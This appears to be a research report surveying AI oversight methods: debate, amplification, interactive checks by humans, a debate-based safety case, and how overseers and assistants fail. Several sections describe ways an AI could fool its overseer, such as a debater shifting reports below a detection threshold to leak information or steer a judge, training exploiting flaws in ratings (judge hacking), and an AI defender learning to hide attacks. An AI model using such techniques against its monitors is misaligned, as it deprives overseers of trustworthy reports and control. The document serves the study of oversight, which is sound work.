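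### When the person carries out a check wrongly

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the person a different role, in a setting with one AI adviser and no opponent, as in consultancy. The adviser makes a claim, and the person asks for details and checks them. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it only after enough checks have passed, regardless of how persuasive the adviser sounds.

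Zhang and colleagues separate two ways for a false claim to survive a check. Even a perfectly executed check may look in the wrong place, so let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person makes no mistake. The person may also carry out the check wrongly, so let c be the lowest probability that they carry it out correctly. The check is sure to expose a false claim only when the person executes it correctly and it looks in the right place, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). A false claim therefore passes with probability at most

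1 − c(1 − q).

In one of Zhang and colleagues' worked examples, an adviser multiplies two 20-by-20 grids of numbers and claims the product is right. The person could check this by redoing the whole multiplication. That method is exact, so q is 0, but it is a lot to keep track of, and they assume the person gets it right 93.8% of the time. A wrong product then passes with probability at most 6.2%.

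Alternatively, the person could run five small checks. Each one multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results, which takes much less arithmetic. If the product is wrong somewhere, at least one entry in the random column affects whether the error shows, and at most one of its two possible values can hide the error. So q is 1/2. With an assumed reliability of about 99.15% per check, a wrong product passes one check with probability at most

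1 − 0.9915 × 0.5 ≈ 0.504,

and passes all five with probability at most 0.504⁵, or about 3.3%.

The extra checks make a true claim less likely to succeed, because it has to pass every one. If the adviser also supplies the right details 99% of the time, a correct product passes all five checks with probability at least (0.99 × 0.9915)⁵, or about 91.1%, compared with 93.8% for the single check. Zhang and colleagues had set limits of 5% for accepting a false claim and 10% for rejecting a true one. The five small checks meet both limits, but the single large check exceeds the 5% limit for accepting a false claim.

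This result depends on assumptions about how hard the two methods are for people. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed mental load of the large check, its false-acceptance limit fell to 3.4% and it met both targets too.

Small checks don't always help. In the paper's running example, an organiser wants to confirm that a conference schedule has no conflicts. This might involve 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If only one requirement fails, checking one at random misses the failure 99% of the time. With a person who is 90% reliable, a bad schedule passes each check with probability up to 0.991, so the organiser needs 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once would be much quicker. A good schedule could also have almost no chance of passing all 332 checks, because the person makes a mistake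 one time in ten. The judge in the factoring debate had the same difficulty.

The proof doesn't need the checks to be independent. The person keeps a score that starts at 1. After each passed check, the person divides the score by the highest probability a false claim could have had of passing it. A failed check sets the score to zero. For a false claim, the average score cannot rise, because the chance of falling to zero at least balances any gain from passing. The probability that the score ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1/20, whatever the adviser does and whenever the person stops. In the multiplication example, each pass roughly doubles the score, so it is about 15 after four checks and 31 after five.

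This lets the model cover some of what H leaves out. c may fall from one check to the next, as it would if the person were getting tired. In one example with stronger checks, reliability starts at 98.5% and drops by 0.1 percentage points with each check. Any number of checks from two to eleven then meets the targets of accepting at most 10% of false claims and rejecting at most 20% of true ones. With more than eleven, the proof no longer guarantees that enough true claims are accepted.

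However, somebody must know c, and it has to hold after every possible conversation, including one with an adviser that gives accurate details in a deliberately confusing form, so an average success rate from an experiment is not enough. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably, and their numbers for human reliability are only illustrations.

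The paper also reports simulations in which one language model questioned another, though without the prescribed checks or the scoring rule. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers without revision, and 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. With a stronger pair of models on the same exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 73.5% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 36.9% of its wrong ones. So asking questions gave Haiku no useful protection once the subject became too hard for it, which is probably what low values of c or high values of q would look like in practice.

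### True statements that still influence the judge

Even a judge who reaches the right verdict may form beliefs about other questions during the debate. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, though nobody has asked about the cause. There may be many true and sufficient arguments that the bridge is unsafe, and the debater can choose the ones that hint at poor maintenance without saying anything false that the opponent could expose.

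Their proof uses the debate protocol for a random H. Alice goes through M's computation one step at a time and reports the probability that the next step gives a 1 rather than a 0. A random draw with that probability then determines the step's result. If Bob challenges a report, the verifier estimates the probability itself by consulting H repeatedly. These estimates are noisy, so the protocol has to tolerate small differences. If K is 1, Alice loses a challenge only when her report differs from the verifier's estimate by at least 1/600.

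Holland and colleagues suppose that Alice knows a hidden fact with two possible values. She shifts every report up slightly for one value and down slightly for the other. A shift below 1/2,400 barely affects her chance of winning against an honest Bob. One shifted report reveals almost nothing, but over T steps with shifts of size Δ, the record's information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the fact is fully revealed. For a shift of 1/2,400, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps, so this particular leak probably matters only in very long computations.

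As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average of Alice's recent reports as well as individual ones. Random differences tend to cancel in an average but a constant shift remains, so averaging over 100 reports makes it possible to detect a shift about a tenth as large. Under this rule, an Alice who reports without bias and is right still wins at least 60% of the time, and one whose shift is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The rule requires more work from the verifier. They claim protection only against the strategy they studied, and Alice would probably escape detection if she alternated the direction of her shifts in a pattern known to the reader.

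The theorem is about leaking information, which is narrower than steering a judge's interpretation. It measures how much someone could learn about the hidden fact from the record, whether or not the judge notices. A debater who always hinted at poor maintenance, even when maintenance had been good, would score zero on this measure because the hints would reveal nothing about the truth, though they might mislead the judge badly. The bridge example makes a reasonable case that such steering is possible, but the proof doesn't show that it happens or how strong it is. This would be hard to show with an oracle model, because steering changes how a judge answers later questions, and H answers every question as though it were the first.

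### Where these assumptions enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at UK AISI wrote one for a hypothetical AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps twelve hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre. The case must show that the system will not sabotage the research, for example by inventing results.

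The argument has four main claims: debate training has taught the system to play the game well; a system that plays well answers correctly except in a small fraction of cases; continued training keeps that fraction small while the system is in use; and errors this rare cannot cause serious harm in this setting. The first three rest on premises about different parts of the system.

| Part | Premise | Support that Buhl and colleagues offer |
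|---|---|---|
| Judge | People's answers contain little systematic error | Trial debates, though these may miss unknown biases |
| Judge | The model that imitates people's judgements adds little systematic error | Tests that it lacks the ability to deceive, which may not work for capable models |
| Debaters | No debater can win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find | A proof, which they hoped prover–estimator debate would supply |
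| Debaters | Small errors within an argument do not change its conclusion | None yet |
| Training | Neither debater could do much better with a different strategy | Signs that training has levelled off, and theory about simpler games |
| Training | The debaters do not avoid winning moves to stop training from reinforcing them | No reliable method yet |
| Training | Retraining during use is frequent enough to stop errors from increasing | Evidence that the developers have set it up correctly |

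Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic error in the judge, since they expect random errors to average out over training. Irving's protocol is meant to weaken the first premise in the table. The judge could then be badly wrong on some questions, as long as there were few enough of them and true claims had arguments that did not depend on any one answer. Buhl and colleagues similarly suggest that debaters might block types of claims that people tend to judge wrongly.

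They also noticed that consulting people only at the end of each branch makes ambiguity harder to catch. As in the iceberg debate, a debater might use a term in different senses in different branches. Unlike cross-examination, prover–estimator debate does not catch this.

The two-part bound from Zhang and colleagues would be useful for the same premises about the judge, because it separates errors in choosing a check from errors in carrying it out. But their proof requires a limit on error that holds in every conversation, which is much harder to establish than the limit on average error over the relevant questions that the sketch requires.

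Holland and colleagues' objection applies to a different step. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so a system could satisfy every premise in the table and still choose among correct answers for its own purposes. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that debate might miss claims in a paper that were true but subtly misleading. They hoped to reduce this risk by also running debates about the system's individual actions while it prepared the paper.

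Systematic error also affects the last claim, that a few errors cannot do serious harm. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotage needs 30 bad actions. If the errors are independent, fewer than one run in a million will contain 30 of them. But with the same average, a third of the runs could contain 30 bad actions and the rest none. Errors that share a cause, such as a topic on which the judge is easy to fool, are likely to cluster in this way. A developer would therefore need evidence about how errors are spread across runs as well as their average rate.

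*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used one to justify deploying a system that already exists. The criticism only partly fits the debate sketch, because much of the sketch's argument is about how to train the system and keep retraining it. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a developer could rely on this argument yet. They wrote that it "is not strong with current techniques" and expected good human input to be among the hardest parts to secure.

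## Whether to look first at the overseer or at the assistants

The debate safety case has premises about the judge, the debaters and the training, so anyone who wants to strengthen it has to decide where to begin. One option is to start with the overseer, look for whatever could fool it, and try to remove those weaknesses before the assistants learn to exploit them in training. Another is to start with the assistants and study what they have learned, why they answer as they do, and which of their errors no overseer would notice.

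### Weak points that training finds

Wei Dai gave a strong argument for starting with the overseer. Christiano had been considering a model trained by reinforcement learning on an overseer's ratings. If the ratings contain a flaw, a capable model will tend to find actions that exploit it. Christiano's first defence was to have the overseer inspect each proposed action before anyone carries it out. This doesn't cover actions whose danger the overseer can't recognise, or actions that do harm as soon as the overseer looks at them. For these, he hoped the overseer would be smarter than the model and could see part of its reasoning. The overseer could then see where the model was choosing to attack and know what to defend.

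Dai replied that watching the model doesn't help if the pressure comes from the training process. Suppose an assistant is planning a trip, and the way it compares train timetables happens to trigger a flaw in how the overseer scores plans. The assistant isn't trying to fool anyone, so an overseer who read all its reasoning would see only a comparison of timetables. But the plan gets a high score, and training makes that way of comparing timetables more common.

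Dai suggested, a little tentatively, that this was a problem of outer alignment (whether the training signal rewards the right thing). Christiano's defence addressed inner alignment (whether the trained model has acquired goals of its own).

The same thing can happen without an assistant. In another of Dai's examples, someone defends a computer network using an imperfect attack detector. They try many defences, and one happens to stop the detector from reporting attacks without stopping the attacks. That defence seems to work, so they use it more. Christiano had already conceded that an overseer who trusts whatever has worked before runs this kind of risk, but he thought a system could not be competitive without reasoning this way.

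Dai also suspected that models had rarely exploited their reward signals in earlier experiments only because those experiments used little computation. The judge hacking that researchers measured in 2026 is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that computation was the only thing that changed.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Dai raised the problem because Christiano and Ought were planning to rely more on reinforcement learning. An imitator learns a misleading answer only if the overseer, helped by the assistants, produces it, but reinforcement learning will teach that answer if the overseer would approve of it, even if the overseer would never produce it.

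Suppose one answer in 10,000 is misleading because it exploits a flaw, and the rest are right. A model that imitates these answers perfectly will give a misleading one 1 time in 10,000, however long it trains. Under reinforcement learning, if the ratio of misleading answers to right ones grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, as in the earlier example of judge hacking, most answers are misleading after 97 rounds.

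Dai couldn't see what reinforcement learning added in return. People usually choose it because nobody can demonstrate the task, because scoring takes less effort than demonstrating, or because they want the model to surpass the demonstrator. Amplification seems to provide a demonstrator at the level the trainers want. Christiano replied that he didn't see how a system that only imitated could be competitive.

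He also argued against imitation itself. The overseer and assistants become more capable with each round, so the model will eventually be unable to match them. A clumsy robot imitating a person stacking blocks might be unable to place the blocks properly but able to copy the person's occasional fumble perfectly. Rewarding it for resembling the person could therefore teach it to fumble, whereas scoring the result would reward its best attempt at a tower.

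### Why Christiano would fix the weaknesses anyway

Christiano suggested limiting the pressure on the overseer by keeping the model close to an attempted imitation. One such method, called quantilising, ranks the answers an imitator might give by the overseer's score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If a fraction p of the imitator's answers exploit a flaw, the worst case is that they all rank in the top q. The chance of picking one is then at most

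p / q.

With p at one in 10,000 and q at one in 100, that is 1%. A model that always picked the highest-scoring answer might exploit the flaw every time. But quantilising also prevents the model from deliberately choosing very good answers that an imitator would rarely give. Dai asked how cautious designers would need to be and how they could work out what they would lose by being that cautious. They would also need a rough estimate of p, which is hard to get for a flaw nobody has found.

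Christiano thought such remedies were tricky but might help. He mainly argued that developers have to fix the overseer's weaknesses anyway. Searching many possible actions for the one with the highest rating is a good way to solve problems, and a deployed system that couldn't do this would fall behind its competitors. But if the system does search this way, a flaw in the ratings would cause trouble during use as well as in training. Amplification also involves search, because the copies of the overseer compare plans and choose the one that looks best.

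Dai thought that searches run by the overseer were likely to be safer than the search done by training. An overseer choosing a hotel can decide to compare only five, and can avoid generating the kinds of proposals that might trigger a flaw. Training is not specific to hotels, so its designers have to choose safeguards in advance for every situation. The difference is real, but competition would probably push overseers towards larger searches too, and an overseer who compares a million plans is under much the same pressure as one who rates a million answers in training.

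Christiano mostly hoped that security amplification would solve the problem. Dai had already assumed an overseer that used it, and was worried about the procedure itself. Breaking tasks into subtasks under meta-execution is rather like programming, and programmers make mistakes that training could find.

### Hidden errors under a faultless overseer

The forum user lucarade argued that amplification would fail even if nothing were wrong with the overseer. Lucarade assumed that no input can corrupt the overseer and that the overseer always behaves corrigibly. Lucarade also assumed that voting works as Christiano intended, that the copies of the model cannot conspire, and that researchers can understand the model's decisions.

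A model trained on examples of H's behaviour may not learn the reasons for it. Suppose H advises a traveller against an airline because H remembers reading that it is nearly bankrupt. The model, X, is trained on the question and the recommendation but not the memory, so it may infer that H dislikes early departures. This mistake is harmless until someone asks for a reliable airline that flies at dawn. Similarly, X can learn to imitate H's corrigible behaviour without learning the reason for it, so X may behave differently from H in an unfamiliar situation.

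Voting removes only the errors that a well-meaning copy could recognise. In the next round, thousands of copies of X repeat the other errors in different forms, and the next model learns from their combined answers. lucarade added that experts would need years to produce enough examples, and that rules of thumb that work at one time may fail later as the world changes. The argument requires all of these problems to occur together.

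Christiano saw the missing memories as a general problem of learning. lucarade disagreed, because a person can ask questions to learn how someone else makes decisions, whereas a model that only receives examples cannot choose what to ask.

lucarade compared the process to a random walk with thousands of tiny steps per round. How far such a walk goes depends on whether the steps are independent. If 10,000 steps of length 0.001 point in random directions, the typical distance from the start is

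0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1.

If the errors all point the same way, the distance is 10. Thousands of copies of X share one set of weights, so their errors are probably closer to one large shared error than to thousands of independent ones. Whether the errors add up over many rounds depends on whether successive models err in the same direction, and lucarade gives no evidence about that. H also takes part in every round and could correct any visible drift. lucarade answered that the dangerous errors stay invisible, and that amplification could add very little capability if H could verify every output.

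The argument therefore gives us reason to worry about the assistants, but it doesn't prove that amplification fails. The toy system gives the argument some support, because the trained model was always less accurate than the answers it learned from, even though the overseer followed correct rules.

### Looking inside the model

An assistant may also know something that the overseer doesn't. Christiano's example was an AI that defends a computer. If the owner rewards it whenever no attack seems to have happened, it may learn which actions hide an attack. Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action it didn't understand. One reply was that an action may work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, so a system that avoided all such actions would be much less capable.

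Christiano later described the choice more generally. If overseers judge proposed actions before seeing their results, they get worse performance, because AI systems learn things about the consequences that the overseers don't know. If they reward results instead, a system has a reason to take control of whatever measures those results.

Informed oversight is an overseer's ability to find out everything a model knows about how good a proposed action is. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed using informed oversight during training. The model learns to imitate the overseer and assistants, and separately the overseer inspects the model's internals with the assistants' help. Suppose an attack on the overseer takes at least r training steps to develop. A version of the model that was still sound could then help the overseer inspect the versions from the next r − 1 steps. If the overseer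 found an attack developing, the trainers would go back to the point just before it began and retrain.

When Dai objected that a slow attack would require inspecting a long series of versions, Hubinger suggested a binary search for the last version on which oversight worked. With 1,000 versions, this would take about ten inspections. But the search could find the wrong version if oversight failed on one version and then seemed to work again on a later one.

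Hubinger expected many attacks to use knowledge that the model had and its overseer lacked, and informed oversight would prevent those. He also thought the overseer could safely be unsure about a model, since the trainers could retrain the model to be easier to understand. Dai answered that ruling out one class of attacks proves little when training has enough computation to find the others. Hubinger expected training to change models slowly, so that an earlier version could always help to oversee the next. Dai was less sure, because a better algorithm might predict where training was heading and skip the intermediate versions. When Dai asked what looking for attacks would involve, Hubinger called that "the hard part" and a very open question.

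Part of their disagreement turned out to be about the training method. Hubinger had assumed that the model would learn its answers by imitation, and Dai was much more optimistic about that version. Hubinger was more sceptical than Christiano about giving up imitation. Hubinger's proposal starts with the assistants, in that it looks for trouble inside the model, but it still needs a fairly reliable overseer. He said it would fail if the model could easily reach some strategy that convinced the overseer it was acceptable.

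In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders reported Christiano's hope that the final model could be more secure than its overseer, though he warned that he was only summarising what he thought Christiano meant. Christiano wanted to guarantee that a model performs well on average and that no input makes it work against the people in charge. The overseer and assistants would look for inputs on which the new model behaved badly. They would need to be good at this only on average, so an overseer with some weaknesses might still be able to train those weaknesses out of the model.

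One reader objected that an overseer could be good at checking models on average and still fail on the model that mattered. Christiano replied that the overseer would spend about half its effort throughout training checking the current model, so repeated failure would lower its average. Developers could also stop training when a model seemed sound and check it for much longer.

Longer searches help a great deal if the misses are random. If each search has a 20% chance of finding a bad input, 20 independent searches will all miss it only about 1% of the time. But if the overseer cannot recognise that kind of input, all 20 will miss it. Christiano's hope is therefore compatible with an overseer who sometimes fails, but not with one who can never recognise some kind of bad input.

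### When neither side means any harm

Bowkis and colleagues describe a case that is difficult for both approaches. AI agents research whether the next AI system is safe, people review the research, and together they produce an overall safety assessment. The assessment can be badly wrong even though no agent sabotages the work and the reviewers are careful.

Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why reviewers might miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Two, discussed earlier, are that training concentrates mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them and that agents with shared weights and data make related mistakes. The other two are that agents may use arguments people cannot follow and that they make mistakes unlike people's. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. A reviewer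 might not check for this because a human researcher would be unlikely to do it. The full paper adds that agents may produce more research than people have time to review.

Other sciences have recovered from errors of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium, an idea that physicists gave up after later experiments and theory. But an error in a safety assessment might lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone could correct the mistake.

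Even if every paper is correct, reviewers can combine them wrongly. Suppose the reviewers start with a 50% chance that the next system is scheming, and then ten papers report reassuring results. Each paper would certainly report such a result if the system were honest, and would do so half the time if it were scheming. If the papers are independent, a scheming system would produce ten reassuring results one time in 1,024, so the reviewers should lower the chance of scheming to about 0.1%.

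Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results would look reassuring in any case. The chance of scheming is then

(0.1 + 0.9/1,024) / (1 + 0.1 + 0.9/1,024) ≈ 9.2%,

which is more than 90 times as high. A thousand more papers based on the same theory could not bring it below about 9.1%.

Comparing papers in pairs isn't enough to find every assumption they share. Suppose papers A and B each independently have a 50% chance of being wrong, and paper C is wrong only when exactly one of them is. Any two of the three look unrelated, but the number of wrong papers is always zero or two.

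According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight methods cannot satisfactorily combine correlated estimates like these. Prover–estimator debate comes closest, but it is practical only when each claim has few subclaims. Reviewers could rely on a few key papers that an agent chose, but they would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents produce a few new results that capture what a larger body of research found. Another agent would test these results by trying to predict the original conclusions from them.

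### Replacing one side at a time

One way to locate a failure is to ask whether it would still happen with a perfect overseer, and then whether it would still happen with perfect assistants. This test and the verdicts below are this report's own analysis, based on the earlier cases, not the cited researchers'.

The word "perfect" needs limits, because an overseer who knew everything would not need assistants. Here, a perfect overseer has no mistaken beliefs, cannot be corrupted and weighs evidence correctly, but has no more time or information than the original overseer. Perfect assistants and debaters say only true things and can work out any answer that follows from their material, however much calculation it takes. The rules stay the same.

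| Failure | With a perfect overseer | With perfect assistants or debaters |
|---|---|---|
| An input corrupts the overseer | Disappears at the top, but other copies can still send up bad answers | Remains if the original question contains the attack |
| An overseer who sees only small pieces misreads an ambiguous request | Remains | Remains, because assistants also see only pieces |
| The toy overseer accepts a wrong seat number | Remains | Disappears |
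| The toy overseer has random faults, as Möhn planned | Disappears | Remains |
| A debater uses a long argument whose false step nobody can find | Remains | Disappears |
| A judge trusts an adviser who is wrong about surgery | Overconfidence disappears, but some wrong answers remain | Disappears |
| A judge begins with a wrong general belief | Disappears | Unknown |
| Training finds wrong answers that an AI judge accepts | Tricks of style disappear, but subtle mistakes remain | Disappears at first, but may return with more training |
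| A judge is always wrong about a few unknown questions | Disappears | Under Irving's rule, disappears if the truth has an argument that survives those errors |
| A debater uses true statements to influence the judge's other beliefs | Disappears | Remains |
| Reviewers treat related papers as independent | Disappears only if the reviewers can see what the papers share | Remains |

Only four of the eleven rows describe a failure that one replacement removes and the other leaves in place. Two of these failures, the faults in the toy overseer and the misleading use of true statements, point to the overseer. The other two, the wrong seat number and the hidden false step, point to the assistants or debaters.

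The request is still ambiguous after both replacements because the ambiguity comes from the limit on what anyone may read, so designers have to change that limit or accept the loss.

It is not known whether to look first at the overseer or at the assistants when the overseer holds a wrong general belief. Judges in the experiments always had some chance of seeing a false argument, so nobody has measured how often judges with a wrong belief would reject the truth if every adviser told it to them.

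### Failures that the two sides produce together

The test works best on a system that has stopped learning. In judge hacking, the model often gives wrong answers because the judge accepts them. Suppose the trainers replaced the model with one that gave only right answers but kept the same judge. If that judge favoured confidence, a later confident mistake would score higher than a hesitant right answer, and training could gradually bring the original failure back. A better judge would stop rewarding such mistakes, but a model already trained on the old judge would keep its habits until further training changed them.

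Distillation also turns H's errors into the assistant's, as happened when H accepted the false answer about passports. Anyone who examined only the later round would blame the assistant. If they retrained the assistant but didn't change how H checks replies, H could teach it a similar error again.

In some versions of amplification, such as HCH, the overseer and the assistants are the same agent, so making one perfect also changes the other. Hubinger expected practical systems to become similar, because the human would be useful mainly before the model had learned to divide up questions. After that, the model would consult copies of itself. A blind spot in the model would then affect both the answers and the checks on them.

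Experiments can still separate some of these effects. Kenton and colleagues approximated a perfect overseer by training a comparison model on the correct answers to their mathematics problems. Its accuracy peaked higher than the model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, so at least part of the shortfall came from the judge. To test a near-perfect assistant instead, researchers could start with a model that almost always solves the problems, train it against the same weak judge, and record whether wrong answers appear and how quickly they become more common.
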